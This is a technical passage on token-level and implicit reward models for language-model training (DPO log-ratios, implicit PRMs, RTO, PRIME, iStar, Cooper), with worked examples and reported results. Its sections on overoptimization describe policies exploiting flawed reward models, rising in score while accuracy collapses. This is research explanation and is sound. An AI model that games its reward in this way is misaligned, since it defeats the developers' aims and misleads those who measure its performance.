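Suppose the reference model answers the pen problem correctly 77% of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 1. The solution multiplies the probability of every right answer by $e \approx 2.72$ and then divides all probabilities by $Z$ = 0.77 × 2.72 + 0.23 = 2.32. The best policy is therefore right 90% of the time. With $\beta$ = 0.2, the penalty is weaker and the best policy is right 99.8% of the time.

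DPO uses this solution in reverse. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

In the example with $\beta$ = 1, the log-ratio is 0.157 for right answers and −0.843 for wrong ones. Adding $\log Z$ = 0.843 to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

Computing $Z(x)$ directly would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The loss for a pair becomes

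$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

The gradient of the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A scaling factor makes this update larger the more the model's rewards favor the rejected answer. The factor is 0.5 when the two log-ratio rewards are equal and 0.12 when the chosen answer's reward is 2 points higher. In the 2023 experiments, the model could degenerate without this factor.

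In theory, the formula does not restrict which preferences a model can learn, provided that the reference model gives every answer some probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can be put in the log-ratio form by adding a constant for each prompt, and that only one choice of constants does this. The proof assumes a language model that can represent any distribution. It does not cover how a real network generalises from limited data, where Razin and colleagues find problems.

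### One decision per token

The derivation so far treats the whole answer as a single choice. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its reward can be split into token rewards, but this sum alone is no reason to trust the individual token rewards. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) provide a reason by repeating the derivation with each token as a separate choice.

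They use a value function that includes the KL penalty. Here $V^*(s)$ is the most that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, counting future rewards minus future penalties. It satisfies

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta\log\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,a)+V^*(s_{t+1})}{\beta}\right),$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the text after adding token $a$. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by the exponential in this sum and normalises the results. Taking logs gives

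$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The log-ratio is therefore the token's immediate reward plus the change in value that it causes, which makes it an advantage for the best policy. Over a whole answer, each $V^*(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the $-V^*(s_{t+1})$ of the next token. The value after the last token is zero, so only the first term survives:

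$$\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0).$$

Two answers to the same prompt share the starting value $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model just as $Z(x)$ did, leaving the same DPO loss. Ordinary DPO training on whole answers should therefore produce token-level advantages without extra work.

In the pen example, the original policy now serves as the reference model. With only a final score and $\beta$ = 0.2, $V^*$ is 0.948 before the choice between 12 and 14, 0.990 after 12 and 0.425 after 14. The advantages, and therefore the log-ratio rewards, are +0.042 for 12 and −0.523 for 14.

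The ordinary advantages, calculated earlier from the same numbers, were +0.18 and −0.72. The log-ratio penalizes the slip less because $V^*$ describes a policy that has also improved at everything that follows. After writing 14, the best policy goes back and reaches the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 5% for the reference model. A policy early in training lacks this skill, so the log-ratio understates the slip's harm for that policy.

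Rafailov and colleagues used summaries of Reddit posts to check whether trained models assign credit in this way. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from "entry level" to "management". The log-ratios changed mostly at the altered words, although the training data had labels only for whole summaries. The team inspected only a few examples by eye and called for a larger study. Chen and colleagues, who developed Q-RM, show a contrary example from mathematics, in which a log-ratio model gives large rewards to line breaks but overlooks the key dollar amounts.

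### Reading a single token's score

The cancellation that the derivation relies on also limits what a model can learn from preferences. Adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to every token reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that equals zero at the end of an answer, changes the total for each answer by $-\Phi(s_0)$. This change is the same for both answers in a pair, so the predicted preferences stay the same. No number of comparisons between whole answers can therefore distinguish the old token rewards from the new ones.

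The table gives three sets of token rewards for a wrong and a right solution to the pen problem. The tokens before the 12 or 14 have a reward of zero in every row.

| Token reward | Wrong answer: "14" | Wrong answer: later tokens | Right answer: "12" | Right answer: later tokens | Right total minus wrong total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-ratio of the best policy | −0.523 | −0.425 | +0.042 | +0.010 | 1 |
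| Bonus for the slip, repaid at the end | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row rewards the mistake, yet it fits the preferences as well as the other two. A log-ratio model can't produce that row because probabilities can't exceed one. With $\beta$ = 0.2, a reward of +1 means that training multiplied a token's probability by $e^5$, or about 148. The 14 started with a probability of 0.2, so its reward can't reach +1. A log-ratio model can't match the final-score rule either, because that rule gives the whole point to a last token that the reference model was already almost certain to write. If the training data covered every possible answer, only the log-ratio row would remain.

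Real data cover very few of the possible answers, so the token scores depend on how the network generalises to continuations absent from its training data. The derivation doesn't guarantee that it generalises well.

Scores are easy to misread even when the model is perfectly trained, because a score near zero may belong to a crucial token that the reference model usually gets right. The correct token 12 scores only +0.042 because the reference model already generated it 80% of the time. A token with reference probability $p$ can score at most $\beta\log(1/p)$, which is 0.045 here, while scores have no lower limit.

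The sign doesn't show whether a token is correct either. The log-ratio, averaged over the tokens that the reference model would write, equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative whenever training has changed the model's probabilities. In the pen example the average is 0.8 × 0.042 − 0.2 × 0.523 = −0.071. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the rewards of preferred answers often fall during DPO. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, which makes them typical of what it writes. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the rewards of both preferred and rejected answers fell, while the gap between them grew.

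A developer can still meaningfully compare alternative tokens at the same position, or the total rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Comparing tokens from answers to different prompts is much less reliable.

### Rare tokens and the choice of reference

Because the reward depends on a ratio, equal changes in probability can earn very different rewards. Take $\beta$ = 0.2 again, and suppose training changes the probabilities of three tokens, each at a different position:

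- from 0.6 to 0.9, which earns 0.2 × log 1.5 ≈ 0.08;
- from 0.0001 to 0.01, which earns 0.2 × log 100 ≈ 0.92;
- from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which earns 0.2 × log 2 ≈ 0.14.

The token with probability 0.01 under the trained model receives eleven times the reward of the token with probability 0.9. Even an increase of 0.0001 in a token's probability can receive a larger reward than an increase of 0.3. If the policy generates such a rare token, that token affects the update more than many ordinary tokens do.

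The large reward is sometimes justified, such as when the reference model almost never generates the step that solves the problem. But a trained model is also least reliable when probabilities are tiny. A preference dataset may contain few examples of a rare token in a given context, so the token's probability can double or halve as a side effect of training on something else. Formatting could have the same effect if the trained model has learned to end its steps with a different kind of line break. Chen and colleagues attribute outlying rewards to the reference model, because its probability is the denominator and a very small denominator magnifies any error.

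Without the reference model, the reward would penalize tokens for being hard to predict. It would be $\beta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, which is −0.02 for the token that rose to 0.9 and −0.92 for the one that rose to 0.01. The rare token would receive a heavy penalty even though training made it a hundred times more likely. Unusual names and numbers would lose points in the same way. Dividing by the reference probability removes this effect, so the reward reflects only what preference training changed.

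The choice of reference model matters for the same reason. If another reference model gave the rare token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the token's reward would be 0.46 instead of 0.92. The derivation holds only when scoring uses the same reference model as the preference loss did in training.

### The implicit process reward model

The examples so far learned from pairs of answers, but in mathematics it is often easier to check whether each answer is right. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to train a log-ratio model on either kind of data and use it to score reasoning steps. They call it an implicit PRM because it learns from whole answers but scores their parts. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also applies the name to methods without log-ratios, such as FreePRM, which estimates step labels from whether the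 final answer was right.

Yuan and colleagues define the reward of an answer as $r_\theta(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. The running total up to token $t$ is

$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})},$$

and the reward for a step is the amount that the total changes during that step. They then prove that

$$q_t = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r_\theta(y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,y_{\le t}\right],$$

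where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer. They conclude that $q_t$ is a Q-value, and call it an "exact expectation" of the outcome reward.

That wording is too strong. The formula describes an exponential average, which gives extra weight to the best continuations. After the 14 in the pen example, the ordinary average of the final score is 0.05. The exponential average is 0.425 with $\beta$ = 0.2, and would be 0.85 with $\beta$ = 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. (Their learned rewards don't have to lie between 0 and 1, so these figures only illustrate the effect.)

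The identity also holds for any two language models, however badly trained, as long as the reference gives some probability to everything $\pi_\theta$ can generate. The proof requires only that $\pi_\theta$'s probabilities sum to one. The identity guarantees that the partial scores agree with the model's own final scores, but not that the final scores are correct.

Yuan and colleagues also compare $q_t$ with the usual way of labelling steps automatically. Math-Shepherd, their main baseline, has a model finish the solution several times from each step. A "soft" label is the share of these attempts that succeed, and a "hard" label is 1 if any of them does. With eight attempts after the 14, the hard label marks the slip as good about a third of the time. They argue that the soft label can be too low on difficult problems because a weak model may never find a correct continuation. The exponential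 average always lies between the ideal soft and hard values, approaching the soft one for large $\beta$ and the hard one for small $\beta$. That doesn't ensure that it is more accurate than either of these flawed labels.

For data without pairs, the team replaced the DPO loss with a cross-entropy loss. If $l$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\,l\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y)\big) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(y))\big).$$

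This cross-entropy loss can use a single answer per problem, but it gives up the cancellation that makes DPO flexible. It requires right answers to score above zero, while DPO only requires them to score higher than wrong ones. The ceiling on log-ratios also applies to whole answers. If the reference model writes a short correct answer with probability 0.01, its reward with $\beta$ = 0.05 can't exceed 0.23, and the predicted chance that it is right can't exceed 56%. Long solutions have much smaller probabilities, so their rewards can be much higher.

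#### Selecting answers and writing them

In experiments from late 2024, Yuan and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 math problems, checked the final answers, and trained scorers with cross-entropy and three preference losses (DPO, KTO and NCA). To test each scorer, they used three models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to generate 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The scorer rated each solution by its weakest step, and the system returned the highest-rated one.

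They also tested each trained scorer on solving the problems itself, which is possible because a log-ratio model is still a language model. The table compares the two results, in percent.

| Training | Accuracy when selecting solutions (average) | Accuracy when solving problems itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
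| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |

When used to select solutions, the team's own version of Math-Shepherd, trained on the same solutions, scored 47.8, and the best publicly available reward models scored 49.1. To label the steps of a ten-step solution with eight attempts per step, Math-Shepherd needs 80 extra solutions. By the team's count, data collection and training together took 38.8 times as much computation for Math-Shepherd as for the cross-entropy scorer. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO scorer did not improve it further, but the labels were noisy and the training method may not have made good use of them.

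Before any reward training, the log-probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (first row) selected solutions about as well as the KTO scorer. Reward training with DPO improved on that baseline by 4.6 points. Simple majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, beat the cross-entropy and KTO scorers when they were used alone. Weighting the votes by either scorer's scores beat simple majority voting.

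The second column is hard to reconcile with the theory. According to the derivation, the model that defines the reward is also the best policy for that reward, so a model that is better at scoring should also be better at generation. Instead, the best model at scoring lost almost 20 points on generation, and the worst was the only one to improve. Yuan and colleagues report this as an unexpected trade-off.

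The gap could arise from the large changes in probability that training requires. With $\beta$ = 0.05, predicting a 90% chance that an answer is right requires a reward of 2.2, so training has to multiply that answer's probability by $e^{44}$, or about $10^{19}$. Over 300 tokens, the average increase is only 16% per token, but training also has to make similarly large reductions in the probabilities of wrong answers that share much of the same text. Changes on this scale can separate right from wrong answers in a dataset and still leave a model that writes badly on its own. In this case scoring did interfere with generation, which matters to anyone who wants one network for both jobs, but less to someone who uses the log-ratio model only as a scorer.

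Yuan and colleagues also removed the scorer's reference model from training, from scoring, or from both, and selection accuracy barely changed. The argument about rare tokens may still hold elsewhere, because the competing solutions in this test answer the same problem and come from the same generator. Words that are hard to predict probably appear in most of them, so their low probabilities have little effect on the ranking. The researchers suggest that the reference model can hurt here, because a good step that both models consider likely gets a low ratio. They think this is useful during reinforcement learning, since it avoids pushing the policy further towards tokens that it already handles well. PRIME uses the implicit PRM in reinforcement learning and keeps updating it as the policy learns.

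### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues had already rewarded PPO with log-ratios from a frozen DPO model, $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$, in April 2024. In their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the policy starts from the reference model. It writes answers to prompts from the dataset, and each token receives

$$r_t = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

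The first term is the learned reward, and the second is the usual KL penalty on the policy being trained. The last token also receives $\beta_3$ times the score of an ordinary reward model that rates the complete answer. This keeps answers from becoming extremely long or short. PPO can safely add up the log-ratios of future tokens because each one is a change in value, so the intermediate values cancel.

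Zhong and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why such rewards should help. Suppose the reward for each token is its log-probability under an excellent model, and a learner must find the best answer by trial and error. With two possible tokens and answers of length three, there are eight possible answers, and a learner given only total scores may have to try them all. A learner given the score of each token can reject every answer with a bad opening, and under a mild assumption it needs at most four attempts. The reduction in attempts grows exponentially with answer length, but it depends on having exact token rewards.

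The main RTO experiment used Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers to general prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers, RTO had a length-corrected win rate of 27.0%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO, 17.4% for the DPO model, and 25.5% for SimPO, a DPO-like method without a reference model. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, RTO scored 20.3 and PPO 16.2 after a correction for style. RTO also matched PPO with one-eighth of the data and kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off.

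How much of this comes from scoring individual tokens? The formula for the best policy gives a partial answer. Without the score on the last token, the policy that maximises RTO's reward is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}.$$

If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the optimal policy is the DPO model, so perfect reinforcement learning would only reproduce it. If $\beta_1$ is larger, the optimal policy moves further in the same direction. RTO's large lead over DPO must therefore come from the balance between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, from the additional reward model, or from PPO not reaching the exact optimum.

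The comparison with PPO is also confounded. The PPO baseline used one 8-billion-parameter reward model to score complete answers. RTO combined a DPO model with a separate 1-billion-parameter reward model, and Zhong and colleagues note that combining rewards can make them harder to exploit. The faster learning fits the theory of token-level credit, but the difference in final quality could be partly due to the use of two reward sources.

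### Choosing tokens during decoding

A log-ratio model can also guide a language model as it generates text, without reinforcement learning. A reward model that scores only finished answers is awkward for this, because comparing fifty candidates for the next token means completing the answer after each one and scoring all fifty results. A language-model head outputs a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary, so it can score all the candidates in one pass. Researchers call such a scorer an autoregressive reward model.

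The theory implies that a DPO model needs no separate scorer, because searching for text the model finds likely is the same as searching for highly rewarded text. A search algorithm would normally look for the partial answer with the highest reward so far plus the best value of what can follow, minus the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the token-level formula into this target, and the value terms cancel again, leaving $\beta$ times the log-probability of the partial answer under the DPO model, plus a constant for the prompt.

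Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial answers at each step. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, summaries generated with five beams beat the dataset's preferred summaries 10–15% more often than summaries generated with one beam did. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and won less often. They interpret the excess length as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

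The log-ratio can also come from different models than the one that writes. In proxy tuning, a developer trains a small model and uses its log-ratio to adjust a large one:

$$\pi(a\mid s_t)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s_t)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{proxy}}(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. This can work because, under the token-level derivation, the log of the bracketed term is proportional to the small model's advantage for each token.

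*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies autoregressive rewards to models that answer questions about images. Such models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, and a score for the finished answer comes too late to prevent this. The paper's method, TITA, leaves the large model unchanged and trains a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to guide it, without human labels. The large model describes an image once, and this description becomes the rejected answer. It then describes several altered versions of the image and merges these descriptions into a fuller one, which becomes the chosen answer.

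During decoding, TITA multiplies the two models' probabilities and picks the token with the highest product:

$$\pi(a\mid s_t)\ \propto\ \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\pi_r(a\mid s_t)^{\lambda}.$$

Suppose the large model gives "green" a probability of 0.5 and "red" 0.3 in a sentence about a traffic light, while the reward model gives them 0.1 and 0.6. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the products are 0.16 for "green" and 0.23 for "red", so the system writes "red". If the two models divide text into different tokens, TITA first converts the reward model's most likely tokens into the large model's vocabulary.

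The abstract describes the signal as a log-ratio between the reward model and the large model, but the loss is the DPO loss with both reference terms removed. Developers can therefore train the reward model once and pair it with different large models. But its score mixes learned preferences with how predictable each word already was. If the reward model gave "red" 0.6 and "green" 0.1 both before and after preference training, a true log-ratio would be zero for both words. TITA's product would still favour "red", much as averaging the predictions of two models would.

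The product formula also leaves out which continuations each token makes possible, because it normalises the probabilities at every step. The exact solution for whole answers would take these continuations into account.

Chen and colleagues report gains across 12 benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5, a pair of open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These include 8.6% on MMVet, a broad test of visual understanding, and 6.7% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. They report similar gains on two newer models, one with 27.5 billion parameters. Training the reward model took 0.4 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for a critic that judges whole answers and 6.8 to 16.4 hours for methods that retrain the 7-billion-parameter model.

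## Reward models updated while the policy learns

In Reinforced Token Optimization, the log-ratio model stays frozen, so it becomes outdated as the policy's answers drift away from the log-ratio model's training data. PRIME and several later systems update the reward model during reinforcement learning as a way to prevent this.

### How a policy exploits a frozen reward model

Any learned reward model overrates some wrong answers. This does little harm while the policy rarely produces them, but reinforcement learning makes highly scored answers more likely, including the overrated ones. Researchers call this problem overoptimization or reward hacking.

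Suppose a reward model for the pen problem gives 1 to right answers and 0 to almost all wrong ones, but mistakenly gives 2 to an answer that lists every whole number up to 20. The original policy is right 77% of the time and writes such a list once in 1,000 attempts. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker:

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Average score from the reward model | Right answers | Lists |
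|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.77 | 77% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 96% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 3% | 97% |

The reward model's average score keeps rising, while accuracy first improves and then collapses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall in the score from a "gold-standard" reward model that stood in for human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), this gold-standard score rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point and then declined. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold-standard score at a given divergence, so the penalty helped only by limiting how far the policy moved.

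Scoring every step or token creates more opportunities for error. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method that values an answer by its worst step, on the reasoning that adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets the policy exploit steps that are scored too high.

A reward model can do well on a test set and still fail when a policy trains against it. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model with a separate scoring head, which reads the known correct answer alongside each solution. The model judged 89.4% of solutions correctly on a math verification benchmark, more than a verifier six times its size. But when it was kept frozen and used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the policy's average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell from 54.9% to 38.9%. Around step 120 of training, rewards jumped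 to almost 1 while accuracy collapsed.

### How PRIME works

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, argue that a reward model has to keep learning to avoid this problem. For most PRMs this is impractical, because each update needs step labels for the policy's latest answers, and estimating them automatically takes about ten times as many samples. A log-ratio model can instead learn from the right-or-wrong labels that the training run already produces. PRIME uses these labels as follows:

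1. **Initialisation.** Make three copies of one language model: the policy, the reward model and a frozen reference model. The reward model and the reference are identical at first, so every token reward starts at zero.
2. **Sampling.** Have the policy write $K$ answers to each prompt. The main experiments use 256 prompts per round and $K$ = 4.
3. **Outcome checking.** Compare each final answer with the known one and give it 1 or 0. For programming problems, use the share of tests that the code passes.
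4. **Filtering.** Discard prompts that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
5. **Token scoring.** Run the reward model and the reference model over the remaining answers and compute each token's log-ratio reward, with $\beta$ = 0.05.
6. **Reward-model update.** Train the reward model on the same answers and outcome labels, using the cross-entropy loss for log-ratio models.
7. **Advantage calculation.** Combine the token rewards with the outcome reward, as in the formula below.
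8. **Policy update.** Adjust the policy with PPO's clipped objective, then return to the sampling step.

The advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|}\gamma^{\,s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big] + r_o(y^i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_o(y^j).$$

Here $r_\phi(y_s^i)$ is the reward for one token, $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is the average token reward in another answer to the same prompt, $r_o$ is the outcome reward, and $\gamma$ is an optional discount factor. Both parts use a leave-one-out baseline, the average over the other answers.

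Suppose the policy writes three right solutions to the pen problem and the wrong one with "4 × 3 = 14". The outcome part of the advantage is +0.33 for every token of the right solutions and −1 for every token of the wrong one. If the reward model gives −0.3 to the 14 and zero to every other token, then with no discounting and a token baseline of zero, the wrong solution's tokens have an advantage of −1.3 up to and including the 14, and −1 after it. The correct "4 × 3 =" is penalized too because its return includes the later penalty, although positive rewards for writing 12 in other solutions can partly offset this.

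Cui and colleagues compare their token rewards to the reward differences $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, which speed up learning without changing the best policy, but the comparison is only approximate. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every answer. In PRIME, $\Phi$ is the running total of the token rewards, which ends at the reward model's score for the whole answer. The policy therefore maximises the checked outcome plus a learned score, and a wrong answer that the reward model overrates can still receive too much reward.

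The policy and the reward model are joint only in that they train at the same time. They have separate weights and losses, so their gradients can't conflict as they can in a network with two heads. The reward model can also lose its ability to generate text, as Yuan and colleagues' log-ratio models did, without making the policy's answers worse.

### Results with and without updates

For the main experiments, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked solutions and initialised all three models from the result. They tested the policy on seven benchmarks of competition mathematics and programming, where it averaged 28.8% before reinforcement learning. The table gives its average after 240 steps with each of four algorithms. RLOO is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, and GRPO also divides each score by the spread of scores in its group.

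| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | Outcome and PRIME's token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

Token rewards helped in every case, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. The 15.1-point gain in the abstract is PRIME's improvement over the starting model after 592 steps. Outcome rewards alone had already added 8.1 points by step 240. PRIME needed 40% as many steps as RLOO to reach the same training reward, and it kept a 3.7% lead in a longer run of 800 steps.

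To test the effect of updating the reward model, Cui and colleagues trained one in advance, called EurusPRM, on about 500,000 additional answers from Llama and Qwen models. Its accuracy at telling the policy's right answers from wrong ones started high but gradually fell when they froze it during reinforcement learning, whereas it rose when they kept updating the model, and the policy also did better. The best policy was trained with a reward model that had no advance training, began as a copy of the fine-tuned model, and learned only from the policy's answers. They suggest that starting the policy and reward model from the same fine-tuned model reduces the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the answers it scores.

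A frozen copy of the starting model would give every token a reward of zero, so the run with outcome rewards alone already serves as that comparison. Cui and colleagues' run with a frozen EurusPRM also kept its checked outcome rewards, which Hong and colleagues' frozen run lacked. This may explain why an outdated reward model limited the improvement of Cui and colleagues' policy but did not make it collapse.

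More accurate token rewards did not always produce a better policy. Cui and colleagues tried rescoring each batch after the reward model had trained on it, which made the reward model more accurate but left training rewards about the same. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 when trained with reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. When they applied PRIME directly to base models, without fine-tuning them first, the models improved quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because their answers had become less varied.

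### Rewards for steps in longer tasks

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the co-training scheme to tasks such as shopping on a website, where an agent may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before each action. Its method, iStar, pairs successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task and trains the reward model on these pairs with the DPO loss. The reward model then gives one log-ratio reward to each step, meaning the reasoning and the action together.

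iStar uses the previous version of the policy as the reference model. Its rewards therefore depend directly on the policy's own probabilities, which makes them open to Pan and colleagues' objection about entanglement. In PRIME, at least, Cui and colleagues found little difference in training rewards between using the current policy and the original model as the reference.

Liu and colleagues also ran PRIME on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

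| Method | Source of reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Outcome | 77.4 ± 1.1 |
| GRPO | Outcome | 80.1 ± 1.7 |
| PRIME | Outcome and tokens | 81.5 ± 1.8 |
| RLOO with iStar | Outcome and steps | 86.5 ± 2.8 |

PRIME's lead over GRPO, the better of the two outcome-only methods, is smaller than the variation between runs, so token rewards added little. PRIME improved quickly at first, then stagnated and fluctuated sharply, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise from scoring individual tokens in long sequences. When they changed only the level of scoring within their own method, success was 76.6% with outcome rewards alone, 82.0% with token rewards and 89.1% with step rewards. These single-run figures suggest that token rewards can help but still be finer than the task requires. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) similarly describes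 token-level credit from sparse outcomes as noisy.

Some of iStar's reported gains are much smaller than they sound. On SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations, Liu and colleagues report improvements of 14% and 48% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, which are increases of about 2% and 7%.

### Updating a separate scoring head

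Hong and colleagues' method, Cooper, keeps the separate scoring head and updates the reward model at every step of reinforcement learning, without using log-ratios. A rule-based checker picks a correct solution from the policy's answers, and an assistant language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then trains on this pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The checker is well suited to selecting correct solutions, since 96% of those it accepted on a test set were correct. But it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions, mostly because it couldn't parse unusual formats. The reward model can reward correct answers that the checker rejects.

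Updating the reward model prevented the collapse. The Qwen policy reached 58.0%, compared with 38.9% when the reward model was frozen, and rewards stayed around 0.5. But the same policy reached 57.5% when trained on the checker's verdicts alone, and the difference was similarly small with a Llama policy (42.7% versus 42.2%). The reward model's accuracy on the verification benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout, so it barely reflected the weaknesses that the updates fixed. Cooper scores whole answers, and Hong and colleagues leave process rewards for future work.

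The reward model's scores may also be poor early in a run, before it has caught up with the policy. *ARCO* (2026) therefore trains an agent on outcome rewards alone for the first few epochs, while its evaluator learns from the same attempts. The evaluator's step scores begin to influence the agent after that.

A frozen scorer can still be useful if it doesn't supply the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a frozen verifier comments on each attempt and the generator revises it. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one, so the verifier's approval adds nothing to it. After this training, the generator's first attempts, written before any feedback, were correct about 30% more often in relative terms.

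### One network as policy and reward model

Other systems use the same weights for the policy and the reward model. *URPO* (2025) criticises the separate reward model as a "static referee" and trains the policy itself to score groups of answers. *SPARK* (2025) reuses checked answers from reinforcement learning to teach the policy to judge and reflect on solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the model solves problems and judges its own solutions, and a rule rewards verdicts that match the known result. These models write their judgments as text, so the scores apply to whole answers rather than individual tokens.

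*EvoRubrics* (2026) shares only part of the network. It switches between two adapters (small sets of added weights), one for writing answers and one for writing scoring criteria. Every training step updates both. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the criteria only when they stop distinguishing between answers.

Using a single network to generate and score saves memory, and Liu and colleagues suggest it as a future version of iStar. But training a model to generate doesn't reliably make it a better judge. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, models could get worse at judging their own solutions from the full reasoning. A model trained to follow instructions scored 87.4 when judging its own instruction-following answers from the final answer alone, but 61.6 when it also saw the reasoning. A model trained to use tools, however,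 scored 88.5 on the same task with the reasoning included. Training the network to judge as well may prevent the decline. In *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a generator and a verifier in turns, the verifier got better at finding faulty steps without any step labels.

### Shared blind spots

A reward model trained only on the policy's answers learns only from the methods and mistakes they contain. If the policy has not yet used a correct method, the reward model may undervalue it when it first appears. PRIME's filter narrows the training data further by removing the problems that are hardest for the policy. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) warns that a verifier trained on poor samples risks overfitting and reward hacking.

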